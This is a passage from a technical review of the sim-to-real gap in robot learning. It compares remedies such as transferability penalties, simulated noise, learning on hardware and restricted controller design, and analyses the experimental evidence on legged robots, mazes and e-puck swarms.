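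The method failed when the arena contained a few small obstacles. With the obstacles present from the start, the robot never learned to recharge regularly. When the researchers instead added them after it had learned to find the patch, the experiment lasted almost 1,000 hours, and the best controllers could reach the patch from only a very few starting positions. Evolving controllers on the robot had removed the reality gap for everything except the battery, but it could not provide enough evaluations for the harder task.

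Walking robots also fall over and break. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* lists 14 earlier experiments in which robots, most of them legged, learned to move through physical trials. The experiments took between 20 minutes and 25 hours, and the seven that used evolutionary algorithms all took at least two hours. The fastest started from a controller that could already stand.

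Recent reinforcement learning can be much quicker. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk forwards in an office at up to 0.85 metres per second from 20,000 steps of data, a little over eight minutes of movement. The whole session took 25 minutes and included 15 falls. People had to reset the robot after each fall and turn it round at the edge of the training area, and safety triggers stopped it when a joint came too close to its limit. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) still advises against training two-legged robots entirely on hardware, because a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which it equates to months of continuous operation. At 50 commands a second, 50 million interactions would take about 12 days, so months would require slower control or long interruptions.

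Falls are more serious for a heavy machine. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a 60 kg four-legged robot learned to walk in almost an hour, including resets, without falling in any of its five learning trials. Its algorithm automatically adjusted the relative importance of the reward for speed and the penalties for rolling and pitching. The robot hung in a support frame that did not help it balance, and training began from a gait that trotted on the spot.

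These results make learning on hardware look more practical than it did in the 1990s, at least for four-legged walking. But a robot that already trots needs to search far less than one that starts with random movements, and the starting gait also limits what the search is likely to find. Neither experiment shows how the same robot would have walked with a controller trained in simulation, so they are evidence that learning on hardware is feasible, but not that it works better than the other remedies.

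### Continuing after simulation

Starting in simulation and then continuing on the robot should reduce the time the robot needs for learning. Meeden thought this combination might offer the best compromise between speed and accuracy, and Miglino and colleagues found that a few generations on the robot could make up for performance lost in transfer. In another Khepera experiment, Nolfi and colleagues used about 30,000 evaluations in simulation and then about 3,000 on the robot.

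3,000 evaluations at 29 seconds each would take about 24 hours. Floreano and Mondada's controllers, starting from random, were nearly optimal after about 32 hours. The comparison is rough because the experiments were not designed to match, but it suggests simulation saved little robot time on a task this easy.

The saving depends on where the simulated search ends. If it ends at a gait that scores well only because of a simulator error, that gait and its close variants will all score about equally poorly on the robot, so the search has no direction to follow. A search that accepts only improvements will hardly move, while one that accepts every change will wander. After *k* steps in random directions, a wandering search will typically be only about √*k* step lengths from where it began. A hundred steps would take it about ten step lengths away, compared with a hundred if every step went in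 the same direction.

If the simulator is only slightly wrong, its best gait is probably close enough to a good real gait that small improvements on the robot will lead to it. Continuation is therefore better suited to correcting ordinary imprecision than exploits. This is consistent with Koos and colleagues' experiment on a four-legged robot, in which ten small steps on hardware were not enough to fix the best simulated gait.

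In the obstacle-avoidance experiment by Silva and colleagues, robots that started with controllers from a simulator with perfect sensors did much worse than robots that started with random controllers. This may be because the simulated controllers all descended from a single parent and shared its faults, while the random ones differed from each other. Larger mutations would help the search escape from a bad start but would also destroy more of what it had learned in simulation.

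*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a robot arm moving a chess king. The researchers trained one set of controllers from a general-purpose model and another from a version of it that had first learned from 10,000 simulated demonstrations. Both sets then learned from 32, 128 or 256 demonstrations on the real arm. In 25 trials per controller, the controllers with simulated training did better in all five pairs tested, and by a large margin when there was little real data. Even if the pairs were independent, five wins out of five would give p = 0.0625, and they were not independent because the larger sets of demonstrations contained the smaller ones. More importantly, the controllers learned by imitation and were never trained to raise a score in the simulator, so they had probably not picked up exploits that they would need to unlearn.

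Reinforcement learning does have this problem. *SimLauncher* (2025) mentions earlier work in which controllers trained in simulation went through "significant unlearning periods" when training continued on the robot. One likely cause is that many such algorithms also learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action. If those estimates come from the simulator, or start from scratch on the robot, they can make a good controller worse until enough real data corrects them. *SimLauncher* uses the simulation-trained controller to choose some of the actions tried on the robot and to provide demonstrations that improve the initial estimates.

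The learning algorithm's settings also matter. In training runs on real robots, As and colleagues found that some widely used defaults can be harmful, while a set of ordinary alternatives gave stable learning across tasks and robots. If a controller trained in simulation fails to improve with further training on the robot, the settings could therefore be at fault, even when the simulation provided a good starting point.

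### Exploiting the measurement

Moving the search to hardware removes the simulator but not the need for a score, and something has to measure that score. For any controller *c*,

measured fitness(*c*) = real fitness(*c*) + measurement error(*c*).

This has the same form as the equation for simulator exploits, so the search will again tend to raise the error wherever that is easier than improving performance.

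The clearest case comes from the six-legged robot in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. The robot carried a camera that also recorded depth, and software used the images to estimate how far it had moved. One of the search methods changed a gait at random, ran it on the robot for three seconds and kept the change if the estimated distance increased. In several experiments, this search found gaits that made the software greatly overestimate the distance. The researchers discovered the error because they measured the final gaits with a separate motion-capture system.

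The search found this weakness with only about 50 tests in a 20-minute run, far fewer than the thousands or millions available in simulation. When the researchers tested a hand-designed gait on the intact robot and with five kinds of damage, the software's estimates were off by up to 11 cm, but on average they were about 3 cm too low. Six tests of one gait are a small sample, but they suggest that the large overestimates came from selection rather than a general bias in the robot's favour. The paper does not report how many gaits exploited the software or by how much.

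The T-Resilience algorithm, a relative of the transferability penalty, compares the measured distance with the distance predicted in simulation and avoids gaits for which the two disagree. A gait could then keep a falsely high score only if the camera software and the simulator overestimated its distance by similar amounts. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found this algorithm less sensitive to the quality of the position estimates than the methods that optimised those estimates directly.

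External tracking is a simpler precaution, and 11 of the 14 earlier experiments the paper lists used it to score the robot. It is less practical outside a laboratory, and an overhead camera does not help with tasks such as cleaning, where success is hard to define by position.

### Exploiting a learned judge

For tasks like these, researchers increasingly train a neural network to classify success from camera images. *ConRFT* (2025), a method for training robot arms on hardware, uses such a classifier and warns that a controller might learn to hold its gripper wherever this triggers a false success signal. This risk arises because training leads the robot into situations that the classifier's training images did not cover.

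*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related failure in a controller trained to open a drawer using rewards from a judge called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the controller also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with a second judge and in a test on a physical robot.

This can happen even if the judge always gives real successes the highest score. Suppose it gives 0.9 for opening the drawer, 0.5 for moving the wrong object and 0.1 for touching nothing. Training makes the robot less likely to touch nothing, so it opens the drawer more often but also moves the wrong object more often. A researcher who checks only that successes outscore failures and that the success rate is rising will miss the problem.

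*CriticHack* edits the images before scoring them a second time, putting back every object that the instruction did not mention, so that moving the wrong object earns no extra credit. With this change, wrong-object failures no longer increased in either task or on the robot. Another option is to keep correcting the judge during training. *Physical AI* describes one such method, HIL-SERL, which adds new examples to its success classifier to correct errors. Like repairing a simulator after a failed transfer, this requires somebody to notice the error first.

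### Dependence on one robot or one room

A controller's score can be accurate yet depend on some peculiarity of the robot or laboratory in which it evolved. Floreano and Mondada checked for this by moving some of their best corridor controllers to other Kheperas, whose sensors responded slightly differently. They also tested controllers in new rooms, in full sunlight and with objects of different colours and textures. The robots still drove without touching anything, although the paper does not give the number of controllers or trials.

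The earlier Sussex controllers for telling a triangle from a square had also evolved on the robot itself, but they failed under flashing lamps because the lighting had never varied enough during evolution to penalize controllers that depended on it. Further evolution in the new conditions may solve the problem when the robot can keep learning. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that controllers evolved to find the battery charger adapted very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings.

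## Remedies compared on the same robot

Most of the experiments so far compare one remedy with an unprotected baseline, or with nothing. To choose between remedies, we need results from the same robot and the same task, because success rates also depend on how hard the robot is to control. Such experiments are rare, and two of the most informative come from the group that invented the transferability penalty.

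### Six methods in a T-maze

Besides their four-legged robot, Koos and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in a maze inspired by Jakobi's, where the correct turn at the junction depends on a light. The search set the weights of a feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass only from the sensors towards the motors. Four of the six methods optimised controllers in a simulator, with ten runs each:

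| Method | Controllers that worked on the robot |
|---|---|
| Simulation only (unprotected baseline) | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation, then local search on the robot | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation with noise, after Jakobi | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation with the transferability penalty | 10 of 10 |

The other two methods used no simulator, and both failed. One evolved controllers on the robot, and the other learned to predict real fitness from a few robot trials.

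On the four-legged robot, those two methods had done almost as well as the penalty. In this respect the two experiments were quite different, although Mouret and colleagues describe their results as similar. This is probably because the gait had only two adjustable numbers and many settings of them produced a good walk, whereas few settings of a neural network's weights will solve a maze. If the first robot trials all fail in much the same way, they get much the same score, so neither evolution nor a model of fitness can use the scores to find better settings. The maze experiment therefore shows that the simulator was worth using, which the four-legged robot experiment could not show.

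Local search on the robot probably failed for the same reason. It started from a controller developed in the simulator, but if that controller drove straight on at the junction, a slightly altered copy usually would too.

The baseline's ten controllers had a published average score of 832 mm on the robot, but none scored close to that. Three worked and scored about 1,700 mm each, while the other seven drove straight on and scored about 460 mm each. The average therefore depends mainly on how many controllers worked, and each additional success would raise it by about 124 mm.

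Ten successes against three gives p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test, which is strong evidence of a difference even after correcting for comparisons among several methods. The tie between noise and the baseline is much weaker evidence that noise made no difference. With ten runs per method, even an increase in the true success rate from 30% to 70% would usually go undetected, so noise may have helped.

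### Robust in simulation but not on the robot

Koos and colleagues also tested the controllers in varied versions of the simulation. Those evolved with noise solved 83% of the versions, while those evolved with the penalty solved only 19%. The controllers evolved with the penalty did better on the robot, however.

If the physical robot had been typical of that set of variations, about eight of the ten noise-based controllers should have worked on it, and about two of the ten evolved with the penalty. The penalty's figure is low because its robot trials favoured controllers that work in the real maze, not ones that cope with many different simulated mazes.

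The noise-based controllers' results are harder to explain. The real robot may have differed from the simulator in some way that the variation left out. Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011), in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, found a similar pattern in simulation alone. In one task, the robot had to find up to four balls and carry them to a basket. One method, modelled on Jakobi's, drew four situations at random for each generation from a set of 30. Its best controllers did much worse outside the conditions that the variation covered, collecting a median of 2.13 balls in the 30 situations but only 0.74 in 600 new ones. The new arena was about 8% larger, and the robot could start from ten positions facing four directions, instead of two positions facing one.

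Pinville and colleagues compared this with their own method, which is based on the same idea as the penalty. It scores most controllers in a single situation, tests one controller per generation in all 30, and uses those tests to predict how the others would do. Its controllers collected 2.63 balls in the 30 situations and 2.23 in the new ones. This relative of the penalty clearly outperformed random variation, but here too its inventors ran both methods, and the comparison involved no simulator error.

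The other explanation is that the noise-based search had not gone far enough. Jakobi predicts transfer only for controllers that succeed reliably under all the variation, and a controller that fails in one version out of six does not. The three controllers that transferred in Quinn and colleagues' experiment averaged between 98.5 and 99.7 out of 100 in simulation. By that standard, 83% is a poor score, and Jakobi might not have tested such controllers on a robot.

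More computing might not have solved this. Pinville and colleagues, whom Koos and colleagues cite on how many evaluations the noise method needs, also used a simulated T-maze with 180 combinations of maze size, starting position and starting angle. With a budget of 3.8 million evaluations, the method modelled on Jakobi's produced a controller that solved at least 150 combinations in 12 of 20 runs. The successful runs took a median of 1.2 million evaluations, and the results hardly changed in the second half of the budget. The threshold of 150 is 83%, the same share that the noise-based controllers solved in the later experiment, so those controllers were about as robust as Pinville's group expected from a successful search, but well short of what Jakobi required.

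Variation still made a large difference in that simulated maze. Controllers evolved in one fixed situation solved a median of 3 of the 180 combinations, compared with 153 for controllers evolved in changing situations.

### Guessing at Jakobi's method

Koos and colleagues could not reproduce Jakobi's method exactly because some details were missing, so they guessed at part of it. Mouret and colleagues complain that Jakobi never gave a general way to choose what should be noisy or how to apply the noise. They think the technique therefore often takes a lot of experiments and fine-tuning, which automatic optimisation is meant to avoid.

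The complaint is fair, but Jakobi did publish many of the numbers for the T-maze, including the ranges for the corridor widths, the starting angles, and the distance at which a simulated infrared sensor first detects a wall (very roughly 7 to 10 cm). These ranges are one designer's judgement of how wrong one simulator of one Khepera might be. A team with a different robot or simulator has to make the judgements again, and the method includes no way to check them until a controller fails.

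The controllers also differed. Jakobi's networks could have loops, which let them retain a signal after the light has gone, while a feed-forward network has no such memory. If the robot can no longer sense the light at the junction, as in Jakobi's maze, a feed-forward controller has to rely on the robot's position or heading to indicate which side the light was on, for example by keeping the robot close to the wall on that side. This strategy depends on exactly how the robot moves and how its sensors respond to walls, and it may be harder to find when the corridor's width and the starting angle keep changing. All the methods used feed-forward networks, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it may have been a harder test for noise than Jakobi's own version.

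The result is best read as what a capable team achieved using a published description of the method. That is useful to a reader who intends to do the same, arguably more useful than the inventor's own success. It is weak evidence of what Jakobi would have achieved on this robot. Jakobi's 60 successes in 60 trials don't settle that either, because they came from a single controller.

### Six robot trials against one

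A more serious weakness in the penalty's advantage is that it got more robot trials than the baseline. Koos and colleagues stopped each run with the penalty once a controller tested on the robot worked, which took about six trials, while the baseline got one. A run that can continue until a controller works will count as a success whenever one is found in time, so part of the penalty's perfect record comes from the stopping rule.

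Suppose a researcher ran the unprotected search six times and tried each final controller once on the robot. If 30% of such controllers work, the chance that at least one of the six does is

1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

(This calculation and those that follow from it are not in Koos and colleagues' paper.) If ten researchers each made six tries without the penalty, about nine would get a working controller on average, and all ten would succeed 29% of the time. Ten successes out of ten could therefore plausibly occur even if the penalty were no better than six ordinary tries. A researcher who repeated the search without the penalty until a controller worked would need 3.3 robot trials on average, fewer than the search with the penalty used.

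The 30% figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. If the true rate is 7%, at least one of six tries succeeds 35% of the time and the average wait for a success is about 14 trials, so a penalty that works after six would help a lot. If the true rate is 65%, six tries almost never all fail, even without a penalty. The missing control, six tries without a penalty, would distinguish these cases. Repeating it ten times would take 60 evolutionary runs and at most 60 robot trials, about as many trials as the ten runs with the penalty used.

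In the penalty's favour, its result came from one search, and running six would take more computing. Its total of about six robot trials also looks worse than it is, because the early trials tested controllers from an unfinished search. The local search used extra robot trials too, and still only three controllers in ten worked, so extra trials don't automatically help. But those trials tested close relatives of a single controller. Six separate searches would produce six unrelated controllers to try on the robot, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

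The maze results support a narrower claim for the penalty than the comparison of ten against three suggests. In every run, the search with the penalty found a working controller after a handful of robot trials, on a task where methods without a simulator failed. It is still unclear whether this success came from the predictions of disparity or just from the repeated testing.

### A six-legged robot with damaged legs

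A second comparison, *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave the penalty and the other methods similar numbers of robot trials. A six-legged robot had to walk as far forward as possible in three seconds, first intact and then with five kinds of damage. The simulator always modelled the intact body, so each kind of damage acted as a large, deliberate simulator error. A gait that relied on a missing leg could score well in simulation and fail on the robot. The trials with the intact robot tested the ordinary reality gap.

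The controller had 24 adjustable numbers with five possible values each, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁶ different gaits. That makes it a much better test of whether a simulator is useful than the two-number gait of the four-legged robot. The researchers made five runs per method in each condition and compared four methods:

- The penalty evolved gaits in the simulator for 1,000 generations and tested a randomly chosen one on the robot every 40 generations, 25 in all. It predicted disparity from the pattern of foot contacts.
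- Local search started from a random gait on the robot and kept only the random changes that seemed to help.
- Policy gradient, also on the robot, tried 15 variants of the current gait, estimated for each number whether a higher or lower value was better, and shifted all the numbers accordingly.
- Bongard's method fitted a model of the robot's body to measurements of its tilt, then evolved a gait in that model.

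A run with the penalty took about 19 minutes, most of it spent computing. Local search could test about 50 gaits in that time, so the researchers compared the penalty with local search's results after 25 tests and after about 20 minutes. The medians below, in centimetres, are derived from the published differences between the methods. The p-values come from the researchers' rank-sum tests of local search against the penalty.

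| Condition | Gait designed by hand | Penalty | Local search, 25 tests | Local search, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 76 | 17 (p = 0.008) | 31 (p = 0.008) |
| Middle leg without power | 26 | 61 | 27 (p = 0.008) | 28 (p = 0.016) |
| Front leg shortened | 25 | 45 | 16 (p = 0.016) | 27 (p = 0.151) |
| Hind leg lost | 0 | 30 | 21 (p = 0.151) | 28 (p = 0.548) |
| Middle leg lost | 15 | 65 | 19 (p = 0.008) | 23 (p = 0.008) |
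| Two legs lost | 10 | 45 | 27 (p = 0.008) | 35 (p = 0.063) |

On the intact robot, the search with the penalty started from random gaits and found one that performed as well as a hand-designed gait. With every kind of damage tested, it found gaits that performed better than the hand-designed one, with which the robot fell over when its hind leg was missing.

Local search was the only serious rival to the penalty. The two methods did not differ significantly after the loss of a hind leg in either comparison, or with a shortened leg at equal time. The paper's text lists the difference after the loss of two legs as significant at equal time, but the p-value in its appendix is 0.063. These results don't show that the methods were equally good, because each had only five runs. The penalty had the higher median in all six conditions at equal time. If the methods were equally good, one or the other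 would lead in all six only about 3% of the time.

Counting minutes makes the penalty look slower than it needs to be, because faster computers would shorten its run more than local search's. The penalty used the robot for a median of 6.3 minutes and local search for 8.5. If all computing were instantaneous, local search could make about 37 tests while the penalty made its 25. On current computers, the fair comparison therefore lies between the table's last two columns.

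The tests without the hind leg exposed a flaw in how the researchers had implemented the penalty. About half of the 25 tested gaits made the robot tip over, and the program excluded those tests. A fall is strong evidence that the simulator was wrong about a gait, so the predictor lost much of the information it needed in the condition where the simulator was least accurate. Counting falls as large disparities might have worked better.

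Policy gradient reached medians of only 10 to 27 cm in the four conditions where the researchers tested it. Bongard's method ranged from 19 cm forwards to 29 cm backwards, and the researchers concluded that it found no working gait in any of them. They then dropped both methods and compared the penalty only with local search for the last two kinds of damage. This saved a good deal of work in an experiment that already needed about 4,000 robot tests, but it means they compared the penalty with the two dropped methods in four conditions instead of six.

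### How well the rivals were equipped

Koos and Mouret, who helped invent the penalty, were two of the three researchers who implemented all four methods. The team described the competing methods' settings in detail and released the code, so readers can check how well each was set up. Some of the settings look unfavourable to the competing methods.

Local search took large steps. Each of the 24 settings had a two-thirds chance of being pushed up or down by a quarter of its range, and a pushed setting stayed the same only if it was already at its limit and the push was outwards. From a random gait, a single step would change about 13 settings. The search used with the penalty gave each setting a 10% chance of changing, so it typically changed two or three. Walking depends on the timing of all six legs, and changing half the settings will usually spoil a gait that has begun to work. A local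 search with smaller steps might have closed some of the gap, although it would also have explored less in 25 tests.

The rival searches' random starting points raise another doubt. The researchers chose them because, in preliminary experiments, starting from the hand-designed gait made no significant difference, whether the robot was damaged or intact. That is plausible for a damaged robot but odd for the intact one, since a search that begins with a gait covering 78 cm and accepts only improvements should finish at 78 cm or more. One possible cause is the camera software, which greatly overestimated the distance of some gaits and could have led the search to replace a good gait with a worse one. If so, part of the penalty's advantage on the intact robot comes from its resistance to bad measurements rather than its handling of simulator errors.

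Policy gradient had far too few tests, and the researchers say it suffers badly from this. At 15 variants per step, 30 or 60 tests allow only two or four steps, and no parameter can move by more than a quarter of its range in one step. The study that inspired this version adjusted 12 parameters instead of 24, started from a gait that already walked and took three hours. The experiment was meant to test recovery from damage within 20 minutes, and the result shows that policy gradient is unsuitable for that. It isn't evidence that the method would do badly with a normal amount of robot time.

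Bongard's method failed, although it had produced walking on a damaged robot in 2006. Its model of the six-legged robot had 30 unknowns: the lengths of two parts of each leg and whether each of the leg's three motors worked. The method had to infer these from 11 or 25 small movements of single legs, using an onboard accelerometer to measure the body's tilt. The 25-movement version took about 250 minutes per run, over ten times as long as the penalty. The researchers blame both wrong models and the reality gap. Some gaits that worked well in the model made the real robot fall over or go backwards.

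The original experiment had two advantages that the later study lacked. Bongard's team made 30 modelling runs, chose the one whose models agreed best, and then tried 30 gaits on the robot. In the later study, each of the five modelling runs was judged separately and supplied one gait. These runs used all their robot trials to measure the body and none to check whether a gait worked. The penalty method tested 25 gaits during the search and one or more at the end, and kept whichever had gone furthest. The T-maze comparison had a similar imbalance. Lipson's older cycle, which tests a gait after each correction, would have been a stronger competitor to the penalty method.

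The researchers expect the two methods to work well together, but they did not test the combination. After severe damage, Bongard's algorithm could first find a better model of the body, and the penalty could then steer the search away from the remaining errors.

The study also didn't include a search in the simulator without protection against the simulator's errors. Every method used the penalty, worked directly on the robot or searched in a model fitted to the robot's measurements. The penalty method's large lead over local search therefore shows that a simulator of the intact body is useful even when the robot has lost a leg, but not how much of that lead comes from the penalty. To find out, the researchers could have evolved 25 varied gaits in the same simulator without predicting disparity, tried them all on the robot and kept the best.

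That control would probably have done badly on the damaged robot, because most fast six-legged gaits use every leg. The outcome on the intact robot is much harder to guess.

### Other direct comparisons

The T-maze study appears to be the only one to test both Jakobi's method and the transferability penalty on the same physical robot. No independent group seems to have repeated either comparison, so the ranking depends on one laboratory's versions of the remedies.

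A few other experiments compare remedies less directly. Silva and colleagues compared simulated noise with evolution on the robot, but used only one starting controller per simulator. Minimal simulation and evolution on the robot can also be compared on Jakobi's triangle-and-square task, but the type of neural network differed too.

In reinforcement learning, new methods are now usually compared with domain randomisation. Fey and colleagues compared it with their corrected simulator, and As and colleagues compared it with their penalty on disagreement between simulators. The newer method did better in both comparisons. But each group also trained the domain-randomised controllers it compared against, and a randomisation range that is too wide or too narrow can make those controllers perform poorly.

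Some pairs of remedies seem never to have been compared on a physical robot, including minimal simulation and a corrected simulator. Comparing these two would be useful because they have opposite requirements. Minimal simulation needs a designer who can say in advance which few features of the world matter, while a corrected simulator needs measurements from the robot and enough flexibility to fit them. A wheeled robot in a corridor would probably suit minimal simulation, and a legged robot with slipping feet would probably suit a corrected simulator. To keep the comparison fair, supporters of each remedy could fix its settings before the first robot trial, with the same limit on trials for both.

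## Nine neural-network methods compared on a robot swarm

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot, Ruddick and Birattari (2021) gave every method the same protection against simulator errors to see whether some kinds of controller still lost less performance than others. They tested the methods on a robot swarm, a group of robots that work together without a leader, each acting only on what its own sensors detect.

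### Twenty robots and five tasks

The swarm consisted of 20 e-pucks in a walled arena of 4.91 m², with black or white patches on a grey floor. Each robot could detect obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and the rough position of other robots nearby. There were five tasks:

- gather on one of two black patches, whichever the swarm chooses
- be on a single black patch when time runs out
- travel back and forth between black "food" patches and a white nest
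- gather in a shelter with walls on three sides
- pass through a gate from north to south

All nine methods evolve neural networks in simulation. The simplest, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 of its 100 networks in each generation and replaces the rest with mutated copies of them. The other eight are versions of three more advanced algorithms. Two of these, CMA-ES and xNES, adapt the size and direction of their changes as they search. The third, NEAT, evolves the network's wiring as well as its weights.

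Hasselmann and colleagues also tested two other methods for comparison. The first, Chocolate, was developed in the same laboratory and uses no neural network. It searches for the best way to combine six ready-made behaviours, such as driving towards the light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch. The second is a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

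The researchers ran each method ten times per task, with 200,000 simulated trials per run, and did not adjust any method to suit a task. All the methods used the same simulator, based on measurements from real e-pucks, and trained controllers with noise and randomised starting positions. The researchers then tested the controllers on the physical robots in random order. A computer scored the trials using tracking from an overhead camera, and no trials were discarded. Testing each of the 450 neural-network controllers once takes about 20 hours, not counting the time between trials.

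In simulation, all nine neural-network methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the robots, their scores fell to only marginally better than the random walk's. Chocolate's scores fell much less, and it significantly outperformed all nine. The few differences between the neural-network methods in simulation disappeared on the robots, so the simulated ranking didn't help in choosing between them. The nine methods might still differ on a robot that is easier to simulate, because scores this close to a random walk's leave little room for differences to show.

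All nine methods trained their networks with noise, which was not enough to make them transfer. The experiment had no noise-free comparison, so it does not show whether the networks would have done even worse without noise. It covered only methods that design controllers entirely in simulation, so it did not test a transferability penalty, which needs robot trials during the search.

### What the random walk shows

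Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the neural networks failed because the search had fitted them too closely to it. The argument has four steps:

1. The random walk scored about the same in simulation and on the robots. Since nobody had optimised it, the simulator must be fairly accurate, at least for that behaviour.
2. All the methods used the same simulator to design controllers for the same robot, so they all faced the same errors.
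3. Chocolate also optimised its controllers in this simulator, and they worked on the robots. The tasks were therefore possible, and the simulator was good enough to design for them.
4. The neural networks still lost most of their advantage over the random walk. The likely cause is that the search fitted them to details of the simulator that the real world doesn't share.

Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. A model that has adapted too closely to its training examples does badly on new ones, and here the simulator corresponds to the training examples.

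The first step is the weakest, because a random walk is an undemanding test of a simulator. It uses only the wheels and obstacle sensors, so it cannot reveal errors in how the simulator models light, floor colour or neighbouring robots. Its score may also barely depend on the simulator's accuracy. In the gate task, for example, each crossing in the wrong direction cancels one in the right direction, so robots wandering at random should score close to zero in almost any simulator. Such robots also tend to spread out, whereas the researchers found that simulated and real behaviour differed most where robots crowded together. Chocolate's success partly makes up for these limitations, because its controllers can use all the sensors and gather the robots on a patch.

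Hasselmann and colleagues saw two main differences between the movements of simulated and real robots. First, real robots clustered more, mostly against the walls. Friction is probably the reason, since simulated robots slipped past walls and each other while real ones got stuck. Second, simulated robots circled in an orderly way, but some real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because the simulator treated all 20 robots as identical when their sensors and motors differed slightly.

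The friction error resembles the sliding error in Habitat, and again it is unclear whether the controllers exploited it. The search may have found networks that used slippery walls to reach a patch, or the networks may have often run into walls without benefiting from the slipping. Rescoring the same networks in a simulator with corrected friction would help to distinguish these cases, as it did for Kadian and colleagues. Hasselmann and colleagues argue against repairing the simulator on the basis of such observations, because a repair prompted by particular controllers and tasks might not help with others. That is a good reason not to design controllers in a corrected simulator, but one would still have been useful for diagnosis.

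### Longer searches and early stopping

Neural networks might transfer badly however little they are optimised, so their failure alone doesn't show that optimisation caused it. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues controlled for this in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (2016). They ran EvoStick 30 times on a task in which robots gather on either of two black patches, and saved the best network from each run after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. They then tested each network once in simulation and once on 20 e-pucks, for a total of 120 four-minute robot trials.

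Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots. Both changes were significant in paired tests.

This is some of the most direct evidence that optimising in a simulator can do harm. Only the length of the search differed; the type of network, the robot and the simulator stayed the same. The changes that raised the simulated score over the last 192 generations made the real robots perform worse, which a uniform drop in performance from simulation to reality cannot explain. In the four-legged robot experiment by Koos and colleagues, the real score only failed to keep up with the simulated one. Neither experiment identifies the simulator error responsible, and Birattari and colleagues call their results preliminary because they tested one method on one task.

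The obvious remedy is early stopping, a standard precaution in machine learning that ends the search before the score on real robots starts to fall. It needs less computing than a full search, but it is hard to know when to stop because the simulated score is still rising. The four stages in this experiment were far apart, so the best stopping point could have been well before or well after generation 64, and it might differ for another task. Trials on real robots could find it, but then the method would no longer work from simulation alone.

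In the 2021 comparison, EvoStick's budget of 200,000 simulated trials allowed about 200 generations, because it tests each of its 100 networks ten times per generation. If the 2021 tasks were like the 2016 one, EvoStick probably searched for too long, and a smaller budget might have improved its results on the robots. The 2016 experiment did not include Chocolate, so we can't tell from it how much a smaller budget would narrow the gap between the two methods.

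### Restricting the possible behaviours

Chocolate limits what the controller can do, a remedy not among the five compared so far. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, took the idea from machine learning, where a very flexible model can fit its training data closely and then do badly on new data. A neural network can respond to almost any combination of sensor readings, including combinations that are useful only in the simulator. Chocolate assembles its controllers from six ready-made behaviours, so they cannot learn a new way of moving, even one that would score well. Hasselmann and colleagues argue that Chocolate transferred because of this restriction.

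The size of the set can't be the whole explanation, though. Chocolate's controllers have up to four states, each running one of the six behaviours, and up to four exits from each state, each with one of six conditions. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways of putting these together, even before the search sets any numerical parameters. The restriction mainly limits the kind of behaviour, not the number of controllers. The neural networks also varied in size, from 50 weights in EvoStick to about 350 in the versions with an extra layer, and the larger ones did no worse on the robots. (A difference might have been hard to see so close to the level of the random walk.)

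A rival explanation is that the ready-made behaviours contain human knowledge of the robot. People wrote them by hand for the e-puck, and five of the six include obstacle avoidance. The neural networks had to learn obstacle avoidance in a simulator where touching a wall did less harm than in reality. On the robots, getting stuck against walls was one of their main problems. Chocolate may therefore have transferred well because its designers had already solved a problem that was hidden in simulation. The methods were also unequally prepared in other ways. NEAT, for instance, ran with the settings its inventors had published with the original software, not settings chosen for swarms.

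Birattari, one of the four researchers in the 2021 study, had conceived Chocolate with Francesca, so the team had an interest in the result. Automatic scoring, random order and keeping every trial guard well against biased measurements, but not against a choice of tasks that happens to suit one method. All five tasks involve patches of coloured floor, and three of Chocolate's six switching conditions detect floor colour.

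An earlier study, *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), had a better safeguard because five researchers from the laboratory invented the tasks without being told which methods would compete. EvoStick still lost to Vanilla, Chocolate's predecessor, which uses the same ready-made behaviours with a weaker search algorithm. In a second round of experiments, Chocolate beat Vanilla. The five researchers had to follow rules about the arena, the patches and the light, so their tasks were not entirely independent of the laboratory's usual work.

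The same five people also wrote controllers by hand, using the simulator but not the robots. Each wrote one controller in any way they liked and another, for a different task, using only the ready-made behaviours. Vanilla outperformed the unrestricted controllers but not the restricted ones. The restriction therefore seems to have helped even people who knew this kind of robot, although with five controllers of each kind, differences between programmers and tasks could have affected the results considerably. It is also unclear whether the programmers benefited from having fewer options or from having well-made parts.

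A method that assembles evolved behaviours instead of handwritten ones could distinguish between the two explanations. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) describes such a method, Arlequin, which works like Chocolate except that EvoStick evolves the six behaviours. If Arlequin's controllers transferred as well as Chocolate's, the restriction itself would probably be the reason, but if they failed as EvoStick's do, human knowledge would look more important.

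### A second simulator in place of the robot

If overfitting causes the loss, a similar loss should appear when a controller moves from one simulator to another, even if the second is no more realistic than the first. Ligot and Birattari tested this in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) and extended the work in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*. They call the second simulator a pseudo-reality.

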